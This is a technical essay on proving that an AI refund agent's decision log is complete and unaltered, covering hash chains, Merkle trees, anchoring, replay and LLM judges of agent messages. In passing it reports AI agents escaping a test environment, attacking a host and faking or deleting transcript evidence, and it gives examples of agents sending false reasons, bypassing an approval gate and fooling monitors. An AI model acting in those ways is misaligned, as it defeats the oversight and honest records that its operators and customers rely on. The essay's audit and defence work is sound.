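The percentages also depend on the mix of cases. Within each condition, a simple method accepted either all eight kinds of record or none, so the 75% means that looking for a trace failed in six of the eight conditions. If half the cases had been complete, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven conditions, the same method would have overclaimed in about 43% of cases.

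The test shows that a valid, well-formed record can lack the one fact a reader needs. The retailer could check its own log by asking someone who did not build the system to answer the eight questions from a few of the 600 records. If that person can't tell who approved R-20417, the retailer needs to fix the record before relying on the total.

### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues use tests of Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that some of them helped to build, to answer the common objection that checking and recording every call would slow the agent down too much. Aegis intercepts each call, scans its arguments for signs of danger, applies the policy and writes a signed record.

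Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. For 95% of calls it was at most 14.7 milliseconds, and for 99% at most 23.1. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the difference. For the retailer's 200,000 tool calls, the median delay would add up to

200,000 × 0.0083 s = 1,660 s

which is about 28 minutes over the whole quarter.

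False alarms could be a bigger burden. Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, the retailer would get 2,400 false alarms in a quarter. With only six errors to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The harmless calls were also things like database queries and file reads, which may differ from refunds. But these errors come from scanning for suspicious content, not from keeping records, so comparing €620 with €500 would not cause them. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but attackers outside the test may be more inventive.

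Saving a record safely takes longer than sending it to a logger. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* writes each decision to disk before it answers, so a crash just after the answer cannot leave a refund without a record. At low load, this step took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, the system could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The retailer makes one tool call every 39 seconds on average, which is well within that limit. A firm whose agents made hundreds of decisions per second would have to redesign the way it saves records.

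### Personal data and secrets

The camera record contains a customer's purchase, a message to that customer and an employee's name. If the retailer also stored every prompt and tool result, its log would become a second customer database, open to engineers who have no reason to read it.

Passwords, access tokens and full card numbers should never enter the log, because anyone who can read the log could use them. The record needs only an identifier for each credential and the payment provider's reference for each card. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring how much sensitive material the redaction software catches, scanning stored copies for secrets, and auditing who reads the logs and dashboards.

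Personal data is harder to recognise. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which deals with the data that agents send to outside tools, points out that standard redaction software would miss "Memorial Sloan Kettering", which is not a personal detail in itself but is the name of a cancer hospital. The retailer's log has the same problem. Removing the customer's name from a refund for a blood glucose meter does little if the order number still identifies the customer.

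Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting access to them and how long they are stored. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that different readers should get different views. A developer might see errors and detailed steps, while an auditor might see policy versions and overrides. A customer might see only the action that concerned them, its stated basis and how to challenge it.

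Removing too much from the log can make it impossible to tell whether a rule was followed. This would happen with Rule A if redaction software deleted employees' names. The retailer can avoid this by logging a staff number and keeping the list of names elsewhere, where an auditor can consult it. Replacing the amount with a band such as "€100 to €1,000" would cause the same problem, because the €500 threshold lies inside the band. Recording only "above €500: yes" would keep the exact amount private, but a reader would have to trust the software that made the comparison and could not match the refund to the payment statement.

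Whether reviewers can check Rule B also depends on when the retailer deletes customer messages. If it deletes them after 30 days but reviewers draw their sample at the end of the quarter, they cannot check the explanations from the first two months. The retailer could draw the sample every week and keep messages past 30 days only for the sampled cases.

Redaction choices are difficult to reverse. In Tallam's design, the system can redact a field before it seals the record, but nobody may edit the record after that, and any correction becomes a new record that refers to the old one. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, restricted access and redaction as ways to reconcile audit with privacy, but they do not establish which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. For now, each company has to test its own redaction by running its rules on the redacted records and counting how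 many verdicts become undecidable.

### The model's stated reasoning

Before proposing the refund, the model may write something like "The camera is back in the warehouse, so the customer is owed €620". If it instead wrote "The customer says a manager has already approved this", the text would alert an investigator to a possible fraud that none of the twelve fields would reveal.

An agent's stated reasoning does not reliably explain why it acted. A model can write a plausible reason that had little influence on what it did, and a fluent explanation may make a reviewer less careful, as apparently happened with Anthropic's monitor for Mythos 5. Stated reasoning is also a privacy risk because it tends to repeat details from the customer's messages.

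In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov distinguishes several levels of verification, including cryptographically bound, replayable and "merely narrated", which sounds the weakest. The retailer can keep the model's reasoning in a separate field labelled "merely narrated", with tighter access and a shorter storage time than the rest of the record. This reasoning should not count as evidence for Rule A, which depends on the approval system's entry.

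Rule B governs the message to the customer, so the record must include that message word for word. How much the model's reasoning adds as evidence depends on what it contains. A statement there that a parcel is lost adds almost nothing to the courier's data. But a statement such as "The parcel is only two days late, but calling it lost will close the case" is a strong reason to suspect that the message was false, and the reviewer can then check the message against the courier's scans.

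## Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

The retailer's argument depends on the log having integrity (nobody has altered, reordered or deleted a record) and completeness (every action in scope has a record). Cryptography is very good at exposing alterations but does almost nothing to reveal events that were never recorded, so the retailer has to support the two properties separately.

### Hash chains

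A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one refund or a whole quarter's log. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who kept a file's hash can therefore check whether the file has changed by recalculating the hash and comparing the two.

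In a hash chain, the software hashes each record together with the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. The log starts from 0 and contains refunds of €620, €740, €515 and €880. The first hash is 620, and the second is 7 × 620 + 740 = 5,080, which becomes 080. Now suppose nobody approved the second refund, and someone changes €740 to €470 so that Rule A no longer seems to apply.

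| Record | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €620 | 620 | €620 | 620 |
| 2 | €740 | 080 | €470 | 810 |
| 3 | €515 | 075 | €515 | 185 |
| 4 | €880 | 405 | €880 | 175 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, the log still has 080 beside record 2, but anyone who repeats the sum gets 810. Replacing 080 with 810 moves the mismatch to record 3, where the log has 075 and the sum gives 185. To remove every mismatch, the culprit has to replace the last three hashes.

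The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing record 3 to €405 would bring its hash back to 075, so record 4 would match again. With SHA-256, finding a plausible record that compensates in this way is infeasible.

The software also has to write each record in exactly one format. Brömme (2026) points out in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that two systems may hash different bytes while treating them as the same event. If one program writes "620" and another writes "620.00", the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the record.

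### Who could rebuild the chain

Because nothing in the formula is secret, someone who controls the whole log can change record 2, recalculate the later hashes and save the result, as shown on the right-hand side of the table. An auditor who first sees the log after that cannot detect the change, because the altered log is identical to the one the software would have written if the refund had been €470.

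Digital signatures stop some people from doing this. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for each record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key cannot sign the rebuilt records. But the retailer has the key, so a manager with access to it can sign the rebuilt records, and an auditor could not tell from the signatures that the log had been changed.

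The auditor needs an earlier hash that the retailer cannot change. Suppose the software emailed the number 405 to the auditor on the evening of the fourth refund. The rebuilt chain ends in 175, so the auditor will notice the change. Sending a hash to an outside party is called anchoring. A single anchored hash covers every record before it, but only once it has been sent, so the culprit could still have rebuilt the chain unnoticed that afternoon.

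Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale to grade how well a log is protected. The last column below adds what someone with full control of the system could still do.

| Level | Protection | What an insider with full control could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only: no deleting or reordering | Switch off the restriction and edit |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Edit a record and rebuild the chain after it |
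| 3 | Signed | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |

Nian and colleagues say level 3 lets a third party verify records without relying on the original system. This is true only if the third party trusts whoever holds the key. The scale ranks techniques and has no level for anchoring, so it can mislead a reader who is worried that the operator might alter the log. A level 2 log whose latest hash goes to an auditor every night is harder for the retailer's managers to rewrite than a level 3 log that never leaves the retailer's servers.

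Protection also doesn't cover changes made before it began. If the retailer first signs its log on 31 March, the signature won't reveal any earlier edits to the February records, and it would make the edited versions look official.

### Merkle trees

With a hash chain, checking an old refund against today's hash requires processing every entry logged since, which is slow for large logs. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed only 3 KB.

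The prototype is based on a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes those results in pairs, then the pairs of pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of the four refund records, then:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check record 2. The retailer gives the auditor the record, *a* and H(c ‖ d). The auditor hashes the record to get *b*, combines it with *a*, combines the result with H(c ‖ d), and compares the final hash with the root. This check, called an inclusion proof, requires only two extra hashes, and the auditor never sees the other three customers' data. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of 12,000 refunds needs at most 14 hashes.

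A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. When the log had two records, its root was H(a ‖ b), and the auditor kept a copy. Now that it has four, the retailer supplies H(c ‖ d). The auditor combines this hash with the old root and should get the new root. If someone changed record 2 in the meantime, the result won't match the new root.

These proofs work even if the auditor does not trust the logger, but somebody has to ask for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. A dishonest retailer could also keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. Each log would pass every test on its own, so the auditors have to compare the roots they received.

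Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the records in the tree. The retailer could label each refund as above or below €500 and then prove that a list of large refunds includes every one in the log. It could also delete the small refunds after a year and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help with the privacy problems of keeping a large log. Both proofs rely on the labels, so if the software labelled a €740 refund as small, it could be deleted with the others.

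Certificate Transparency applies the same mathematics to public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. The log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. According to the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet's main standards body, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof from the log, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log is faulty. The retailer could likewise send the customer a signed receipt with each refund. A customer whose receipt matched no record would then have proof that the log was missing one.

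### An anchored log for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques in a working prototype. The prototype chains the records of an agent's actions, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 records, and links each tree's root to the one before. It then publishes the resulting 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single operator can rewrite it.

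To test the prototype, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and counted how often the software noticed:

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

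The chain did not detect changes to the last record, because no later hash depends on it. In the four-refund example, deleting record 4 leaves a valid chain of three. The bottom row shows the rebuilt log, which only anchoring detected. These percentages mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. They do not estimate how often it would catch real culprits, who can choose where and when to interfere.

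Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, and each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The retailer's 200,000 tool calls would therefore fill about 100 MB. At assumed prices, anchoring 100,000 events cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, the retailer would pay about $4.60 a quarter.

The batch size determines how long recent records stay unprotected. At one tool call every 39 seconds, a batch of 100 takes about 65 minutes to fill, and an intruder could rewrite its records before then. Batches of 10 would cut the wait to six and a half minutes and raise the cost to about $46.

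The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five arrangements on paper and concluded that a public chain is justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. If they have, a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. The retailer already has an auditor, so emailing the auditor the latest hash each night would provide most of the protection it needs.

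The paper acknowledges that its prototype does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, or that records written after an intruder takes over the machine are genuine. If the records are lost, an anchored hash cannot be used to reconstruct events. An operator may also delay anchoring to leave more time for changes, so someone has to check that the hashes arrive on schedule. Most of the tests used artificial data, with only 38 events from real agents, and none compared the system with alternatives to a blockchain.

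Brömme's paper proposes a similar design but does not build or test it. Its strongest argument for keeping evidence outside the agents' environment comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. An operator may therefore need to protect the log from its own agents as well as from its staff.

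Brömme also notes that anchoring shows only that a record existed in a certain form by the time it was anchored. The record could still be false, because a compromised logger could replace a real event with a harmless invention before hashing it. Anchoring also doesn't establish the order of events within a batch. Keller's approval and the camera payment were seconds apart, so they would probably share an anchor. The auditor could confirm that both records existed by, say, 15:00, but would have to rely on the retailer's software to show that the approval came first. An approval system with its own clock and its own anchored log would provide better evidence for Rule A.

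### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain is computed only from the records in the log. If the agent pays €900 between the second and third refunds and nothing records it, the software links the third record to the second as usual. Every hash is correct, every signature is valid, and the auditor's copy of the root matches. No calculation on the log can reveal the payment, because the log would be identical if the payment had never happened.

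Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason. Their system can detect the loss of a whole batch, because the next batch refers to it, but it can't detect an event that someone suppressed before it was recorded. The retailer therefore needs other safeguards at different points between the agent and the payment.

The most effective measure is to route every refund through the enforcement point. If the payment provider accepts the retailer's refunds only with a credential that the enforcement point holds, the agent cannot issue a refund any other way. The retailer still has to ensure that no old copies of the credential are in use. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could attest which version of the gateway software is running, so that an outsider could compare it with a published version. They leave this to future work,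 and such attestation would not rule out a second route around the gateway.

Sequence numbers reveal records that disappear on the way to the log. The enforcement point gave the camera refund the number R-20417 when the request arrived. If the log goes straight from R-20416 to R-20418, the refund's record is missing. This works only if one component assigns the number before another writes the record. If the logger numbers records as it writes them, a lost event never gets a number and leaves no gap. A payment that bypasses the enforcement point also gets no number, so it leaves no gap either.

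Start and end markers help identify actions that stop halfway. The enforcement point could write "payment started" before releasing a call and "payment finished" when the provider answers. If the log showed a start without an end, the retailer would know to ask the provider whether the money moved. Markers also help explain missing entries. Nian and colleagues note that a record with no approval phase could mean either that there was no approval or that the software failed to record one, and they treat the general problem as open. If the logger records the number of refunds every hour, even when it is zero, an auditor can distinguish an hour without refunds from a broken logger.

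The retailer runs the software that all these safeguards depend on, so an independent check has to compare the log with a source the retailer does not control. Similarly, Brömme writes that monitoring software can check for missing events only if an independent source defines which events to expect.

### 603 refunds against 600

The payment provider's statement for the quarter lists 603 refunds above €500, but the retailer's log has 600. The log's hash chain is intact, its sequence numbers have no gaps, and every start marker has a matching end.

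The first step is to match individual payments by the provider's reference numbers, since equal totals can hide errors. If the log had also contained three refunds that the provider rejected, both totals would have been 603 and the missing records would have gone unnoticed. Dates need care too, because a refund made at 23:58 on the last day of the quarter may appear on the next statement. In this case, all 600 logged refunds match a payment, and three payments have no record in the log.

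The three refunds went out within eight minutes of each other on the evening of 17 March. The decision log has no entries for them, but the developers' debugging trace contains three connection errors from the same minutes. An engineer traces these errors to a retry function in the payment tool, written before the retailer installed the enforcement point. When the tool could not reach the enforcement point after two attempts, the function sent the refund directly to the provider over an older connection and wrote no decision record. The older connection had its own credential, which nobody had cancelled.

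This finding refutes the retailer's claims that every refund on the statement has a decision record and that the agent had no other way to pay. The log covers 600 of 603 large refunds, or 99.5%, but the three that bypassed the enforcement point probably bypassed the approval step too. The retailer has to search the approval system before it can reach a conclusion about them.

It also has to cancel the old credential and check the smaller refunds, which could have taken the same route. The three payments should be added to the log as new entries that give the date of discovery and cite the provider's statement as their source. Inserting them at 17 March to make the log look complete would require rebuilding the chain, and the auditor could detect that from the hashes it already holds.

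A matching statement would have been good evidence that the log included every refund paid through the provider. Store credit never passes through the provider, so the retailer would need another source to check it against, such as the balances that customers see in their accounts. Refused requests leave no record outside the retailer, so the sequence numbers are the best available evidence that all of them were logged. The safety case should state that this evidence depends on the retailer's own software.

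### What can be recovered without a log

Sometimes only the agent's output survives, for instance because someone copied it into an email and the system later deleted the records. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to tell which of several cooperating agents wrote each part of such a text.

Each agent gets a secret key that slightly changes how likely its language model is to choose each token (a word or part of a word). Readers don't notice the difference. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the text and calculates how well each key fits the words inside it. A change in the best-fitting key probably marks where one agent's contribution ends and another's begins.

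In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, while ordinary language models guessing from the text alone identified less than a third correctly. The method was much less accurate at finding which agent had caused a failure. With complete transcripts, three standard procedures named the right agent 33% to 54% of the time. With the agents' names removed, they were right 22% to 24% of the time using the hidden signal and at most about 4% without it. Someone who relied on the signal to assign blame would therefore still be wrong about three times in four.

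If the retailer used one agent to assess claims and another to write to customers, the method might show which of them produced the sentence "the courier lost your parcel". It would not help with the three missing refunds, because a payment contains no prose to carry the signal. It also could not show whether an employee approved anything.

The method also cannot repair a log's integrity. A signal in the text is evidence of which agent wrote it, but does not show whether somebody later changed an amount or an approval time in a separate record. The method must be in place before the agents write, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The tests assumed honest agents, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge the signal. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, states that this kind of recovery supports neither policy checks nor the repair of altered records, and is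 no substitute for good logging.

### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In Britain, people went to prison because of computer records that were wrong and that the system's supplier could alter. Subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, began using an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster responsible. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which was difficult for subpostmasters because they had no access to the system's inner workings.

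The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses and gains that were not real. People at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that a later version had the same problem. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, is leaving the detailed evidence for this to a later volume. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. It also reports 13 suicides.

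According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office also told a parliamentary committee in writing in 2015 that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit or remove a transaction once it was in a branch's accounts. This was untrue. When subpostmasters sued, Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could insert transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied this, then accepted shortly before the trial that he was right. By then the Post Office's expert, relying on Fujitsu's account, had told the court that he had "established" the opposite. The High Court ruled against the Post Office in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019), and the judge compared its refusal to accept that Horizon could be at fault to maintaining that the Earth is flat.

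A hash chain would have solved only part of this. If a software fault creates a false shortfall, the record is wrong from the start, and the chain preserves the error. If Fujitsu had controlled the chain, it could also have inserted transactions as valid new records. Signing keys held only in the branches could have exposed such insertions, because Fujitsu could not have signed them. A copy of each day's final hash in the branch would have exposed later edits. To find the false shortfalls, someone would have had to compare Horizon with outside records, such as bank statements or a cash count.

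The name on a record could also be misleading. Many subpostmasters reported transactions that appeared while their branch was closed. According to a document in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's collection, when Horizon automatically reversed a transaction, the reversal could be recorded under the identity of the user who had entered the original, even though the software had made it. The retailer would create the same problem if its retry function sent payments under Maria Keller's staff number, and she might have to explain refunds she had never seen.

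## Checking the log against the rules

Once the retailer has matched its log to the payment provider's statement, a short program can test Rule A. For each refund, the program finds the version of the rule that applied at the time and looks for a valid approval.

### A procedure for Rule A

```
for each refund in the log:
    if the amount or payment time is missing:
        report UNDECIDABLE and go to the next refund
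    version = the version of Rule A in force at the payment time
    if amount <= version.threshold: go to the next refund

    verdict = VIOLATE
    for each approval that has this refund's number:
        test 1: the approved amount equals the amount paid
        test 2: the approval time is before the payment time
        test 3: the approver is a named employee
        if all three are true: verdict = COMPLY, stop looking
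        if none is false but some are unknown: verdict = UNDECIDABLE
    if verdict = VIOLATE and the approval records have a gap
            before the payment time: verdict = UNDECIDABLE
    report verdict
```

The program looks up the version before it applies the threshold, because a new version may change the threshold. It returns "undecidable" for a missing field only if that field could affect the answer, so a late approval fails whether or not it names the approver. The last test checks whether the approval system was recording at the time, because otherwise a missing approval would not prove a violation.

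Test 2 is sensitive to small clock errors because the enforcement point releases a held payment as soon as the approval arrives. Maria Keller's approval of the €620 camera refund came three seconds before the payment. If the approval system's clock had been five seconds fast, the program would have reported a violation. It is safer to compare two times from the same clock, such as when the enforcement point received the approval and when it released the call.

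### 585, 4 and 11

The program finds 600 refunds above €500 in the quarter's log. Of these, 585 comply, 4 violate Rule A and 11 are undecidable.

One violation is the €740 refund that the agent paid while the decision service was down. The other three happened on a Saturday in February, when an engineer had left the enforcement point in "observe" mode. In the 11 undecidable cases, an approval arrived before the payment but the approver's name is blank, so the agent could have approved its own request through a service account.

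The three refunds that never reached the log also belong in the total, and the retailer has not yet established whether anyone approved them. It can therefore show compliance for 585 of 603 large refunds, or 97.0%. There are at least 4 violations, and at most

4 + 11 + 3 = 18

A manager who wants a single, better-looking figure could drop the undecidable cases or count them as compliant:

| Treatment of the undecidable cases | Calculation | Reported compliance |
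|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 585 / 589 | 99.3% |
| Count them as compliant | 596 / 600 | 99.3% |
| Count only what the log shows | 585 / 600 | 97.5% |
| The same, with the 3 unlogged refunds | 585 / 603 | 97.0% |

The 99.3% figure is the best case, because even if all 14 doubtful refunds had proper approvals, the rate would be 599 of 603, which is also 99.3%. Leaving those refunds out assumes that they resemble the others, but the fault that erased a name may also have let the agent approve its own request.

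Dropping undecidable refunds also rewards poor record-keeping. If someone erased the approval data for the 4 violations, those refunds would become undecidable, and the reported compliance rate would rise to 585 of 585, or 100%. The share of refunds proven compliant would remain 97.0%.

Auditors guard against this when they test a sample. Under both ISAE 3402 and the sampling standard of Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), an item that the auditor cannot test counts as a deviation. The auditor may pick a replacement only if the test does not apply to the item. By that convention, the retailer has 18 deviations. It should still report the 4 proven violations separately, because calling all 18 violations would accuse employees of breaches that may not have happened.

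A violation of Rule A is still a violation after a later review. But the review matters for the claim "governed as intended", which allows for breaches that staff handled under an existing procedure. For each of the four violations, the retailer has to show that the head of customer operations reviewed the payment within five working days. If one review is missing, the claim is false for the quarter.

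### Replaying past decisions

The program tests whether the refunds followed Rule A, but not whether the enforcement point reached the right decision at the time. The retailer can test that by replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the same version of the rule and comparing the result with the recorded decision. For the camera refund, an engineer loads version 3, enters the €620 and the other recorded facts, and should get "approval required". A different answer means the record is wrong, another version was running, or the decision depended on something nobody recorded.

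Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the documentation of an open-source decision service, lists what such a replay needs. Each record holds the input, the result, the time and the revision of the policy. Some rules also call functions whose output can change, such as a request to another server. For example, a rule that limits total refunds per order might request the earlier total from the payment provider. If the engineer repeated the request in April, the total would include refunds made since. The software can store the original output for "debugging and decision replay".

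The stored answers can be lost. If a record is too large to upload, the software discards them and sends the rest. Operators can also mask fields, exclude whole classes of decisions, or set a rate limit above which the software drops records. A revision number is useful only if the retailer has kept a copy of that revision.

Gaps in the logs limited the analysis in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a 2026 study of agents for compliance and data operations. The study could compare which tools the agents had called, but the logs did not consistently preserve the arguments and results of those calls. When the software could not extract a decision from the model's text, it recorded a default such as "investigate", and the logs did not show which decisions were defaults.

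Existing products often replay old requests for a different purpose. Styra's management system for Open Policy Agent has a replay button that loads a past input and evaluates it under the current policy. Solozobov notes that Permit.io also runs historical checks against a chosen decision service. This is a good way to try out a change. Before lowering the threshold to €400, the retailer could replay the quarter and count how many more approvals its staff would have to give.

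Judging old refunds by today's rule can produce false verdicts. If the retailer lowers the threshold to €400 in May, replaying an unapproved €450 refund from March would suggest a violation, although it needed no approval at the time. If the retailer instead raises the threshold to €800, the unapproved €740 refund would appear to comply. The person running the replay has to use the version of the rule that was in force on the payment date, as the program does.

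Styra's documentation also shows how a replay can leave out part of the original check. In one example, the live rule verifies the signature on a login token before reading it. Because the log may mask the token, the rule instead reads a stored, decoded copy during replay and doesn't verify any signature. The replay could reproduce the decision without testing whether the token was genuine. By default, Styra archives decision records for only 14 days and keeps them searchable for 3, so a retailer that waited until the end of the quarter to replay them would have lost most of them.

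A successful replay shows that the software was consistent, but the rule in the software may still be wrong. If an engineer had typed €5,000 instead of €500, the enforcement point would have approved a €640 refund in March and would approve it again in every replay. To catch this error, someone has to write the checking program from the approved text of Rule A, without copying the enforcement point's code.

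### Why rerunning the agent gives different answers

Rerunning the whole agent on the customer's original message may not produce the same proposed refund. A language model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs can differ from the first sentence. The supplier may also have updated the model, and the warehouse record that the agent looks up may have changed.

Switching off the random choice does not fully stop a model's verdicts from changing. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, had a model assess 400 customer service transcripts with the random choice off, then repeated the test two months later with the same model and prompt. The only relevant change was a newer version of the software that runs the model. The model gave the same verdict both times on 289 transcripts. With a different prompt, 392 of the 400 verdicts stayed the same, so a stable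 result with one prompt does not guarantee stable results with others.

Replaying the enforcement decision avoids most of this trouble because the model's proposal is part of the recorded input. The decision service evaluates the recorded request to refund €620 on order 5518, whether or not the model would make the same request again. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer outside the agent, limits replay in this way, reevaluating the recorded request without running the agent's reasoning or repeating the payment. *AI Space Physics* (2026) likewise requires the same policy version and declared context to reproduce the decision, and states that this does not reconstruct how the model arrived at its request.

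An engineer who wants to replay more of the agent's program can use the model's recorded answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents a system that answers each request to the model by looking up the stored response in the log. A strict mode reruns the surrounding code, compares every event with the original and stops at the first difference. Code that reads the current time fails this test, for instance, so the engineer learns that the time should have been recorded as an input.

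The same problem arises if the enforcement point relies on a language model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether to block each tool call. The retailer could store such a classifier's verdicts, but rerunning it might not reproduce them all. For Rule A, ordinary code that compares two numbers is easier to audit.

### Judging whether a reason was true

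No such program can decide Rule B, which requires the reason given to the customer to be true. Nian and colleagues limit their account of checkable policies to structural rules, and leave as an open problem which rules about meaning could ever be settled from a log. Checking Rule B requires reading the message and comparing it with the courier and warehouse records. The retailer could ask people to do this, or use a language model as a judge, which could read all 12,000 messages.

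According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. A judge that reads every message can likewise miss false ones, so the retailer needs to know how many it misses and how many true messages it flags.

Mohammadi's test resembles the retailer's case because it used a simulated refund desk. Of the 400 transcripts, 100 were correct and 300 contained one deliberate fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check. A model given only the customer's request and the final reply wrongly flagged 33 of the 100 correct transcripts. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it caught 257 of the 300 faults (86%) and raised no false alarms.

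The step-checking judge did poorly on the kind of fault closest to a breach of Rule B. In 50 transcripts, the agent did everything properly but added an invented promise to its reply. The judge caught only 9 of these, made up of all 8 that contained a particular sentence about a voucher and 1 of the 42 with other wording. In one case, the reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. The test used only four invented sentences, and the judge was a fairly small model, so stronger models may do considerably better.

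Other measurements also vary widely with the task:

- *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a judge to find breaches of procedure by retail and airline agents. People checked 150 of its assessments and agreed with 89.3%.
- *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes from false ones on tau2-bench, a set of customer service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no configuration scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.
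- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges accepted between about 9% and 38% of failed runs, depending on the judge, the method and the agent. Some of the errors were missed constraints, such as a requirement to choose the cheapest item.

We can't tell from an accuracy of 89.3% how many of the false messages a judge would catch. If 2% of the retailer's messages were false, a judge that passed every message would be 98% accurate and would catch none of the false ones.

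A judge can also record a fault that never reaches the final report. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. None of these were counted as failures, because the software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the judge's scores or notes. The retailer should plant a few false messages and check that they reach the final report.

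### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose 240 of the 12,000 messages (2%) gave a false reason, and the judge caught 18% of them, as with Mohammadi's invented promises. With no false alarms, the retailer would report 43 false messages, far fewer than the actual 240. But 0 false alarms in 100 transcripts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would also flag 423 of the 11,760 true messages, and the retailer would report 466, nearly twice the actual number.

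A formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for both kinds of error:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the true share of false messages, and q is the share of all messages that the judge flags. The judge correctly flags a share s of the false messages and wrongly flags a share f of the true ones. With 466 flags, q is 3.88%. If s is 18% and f is 3.6%, p is about 2%, which is correct.

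The result is fragile when most flags are false alarms. If f were really 3.0%, the same 466 flags would imply about 700 false messages. If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less however many messages are actually false, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that no estimate can be made in that case.

The error rates may also differ between sets of transcripts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of the real successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If the retailer measured its judge on simple cases about missing parcels, it could not safely apply the results to long disputes about damaged goods.

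Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample in which every case has a known chance of selection. In its simplest form, the retailer would draw 5% of all the messages, or 600, so each one stands for 20. Suppose people find 10 false messages that the judge had passed and 21 true ones that it had flagged. The corrected count is

466 + 20 × (10 − 21) = 246

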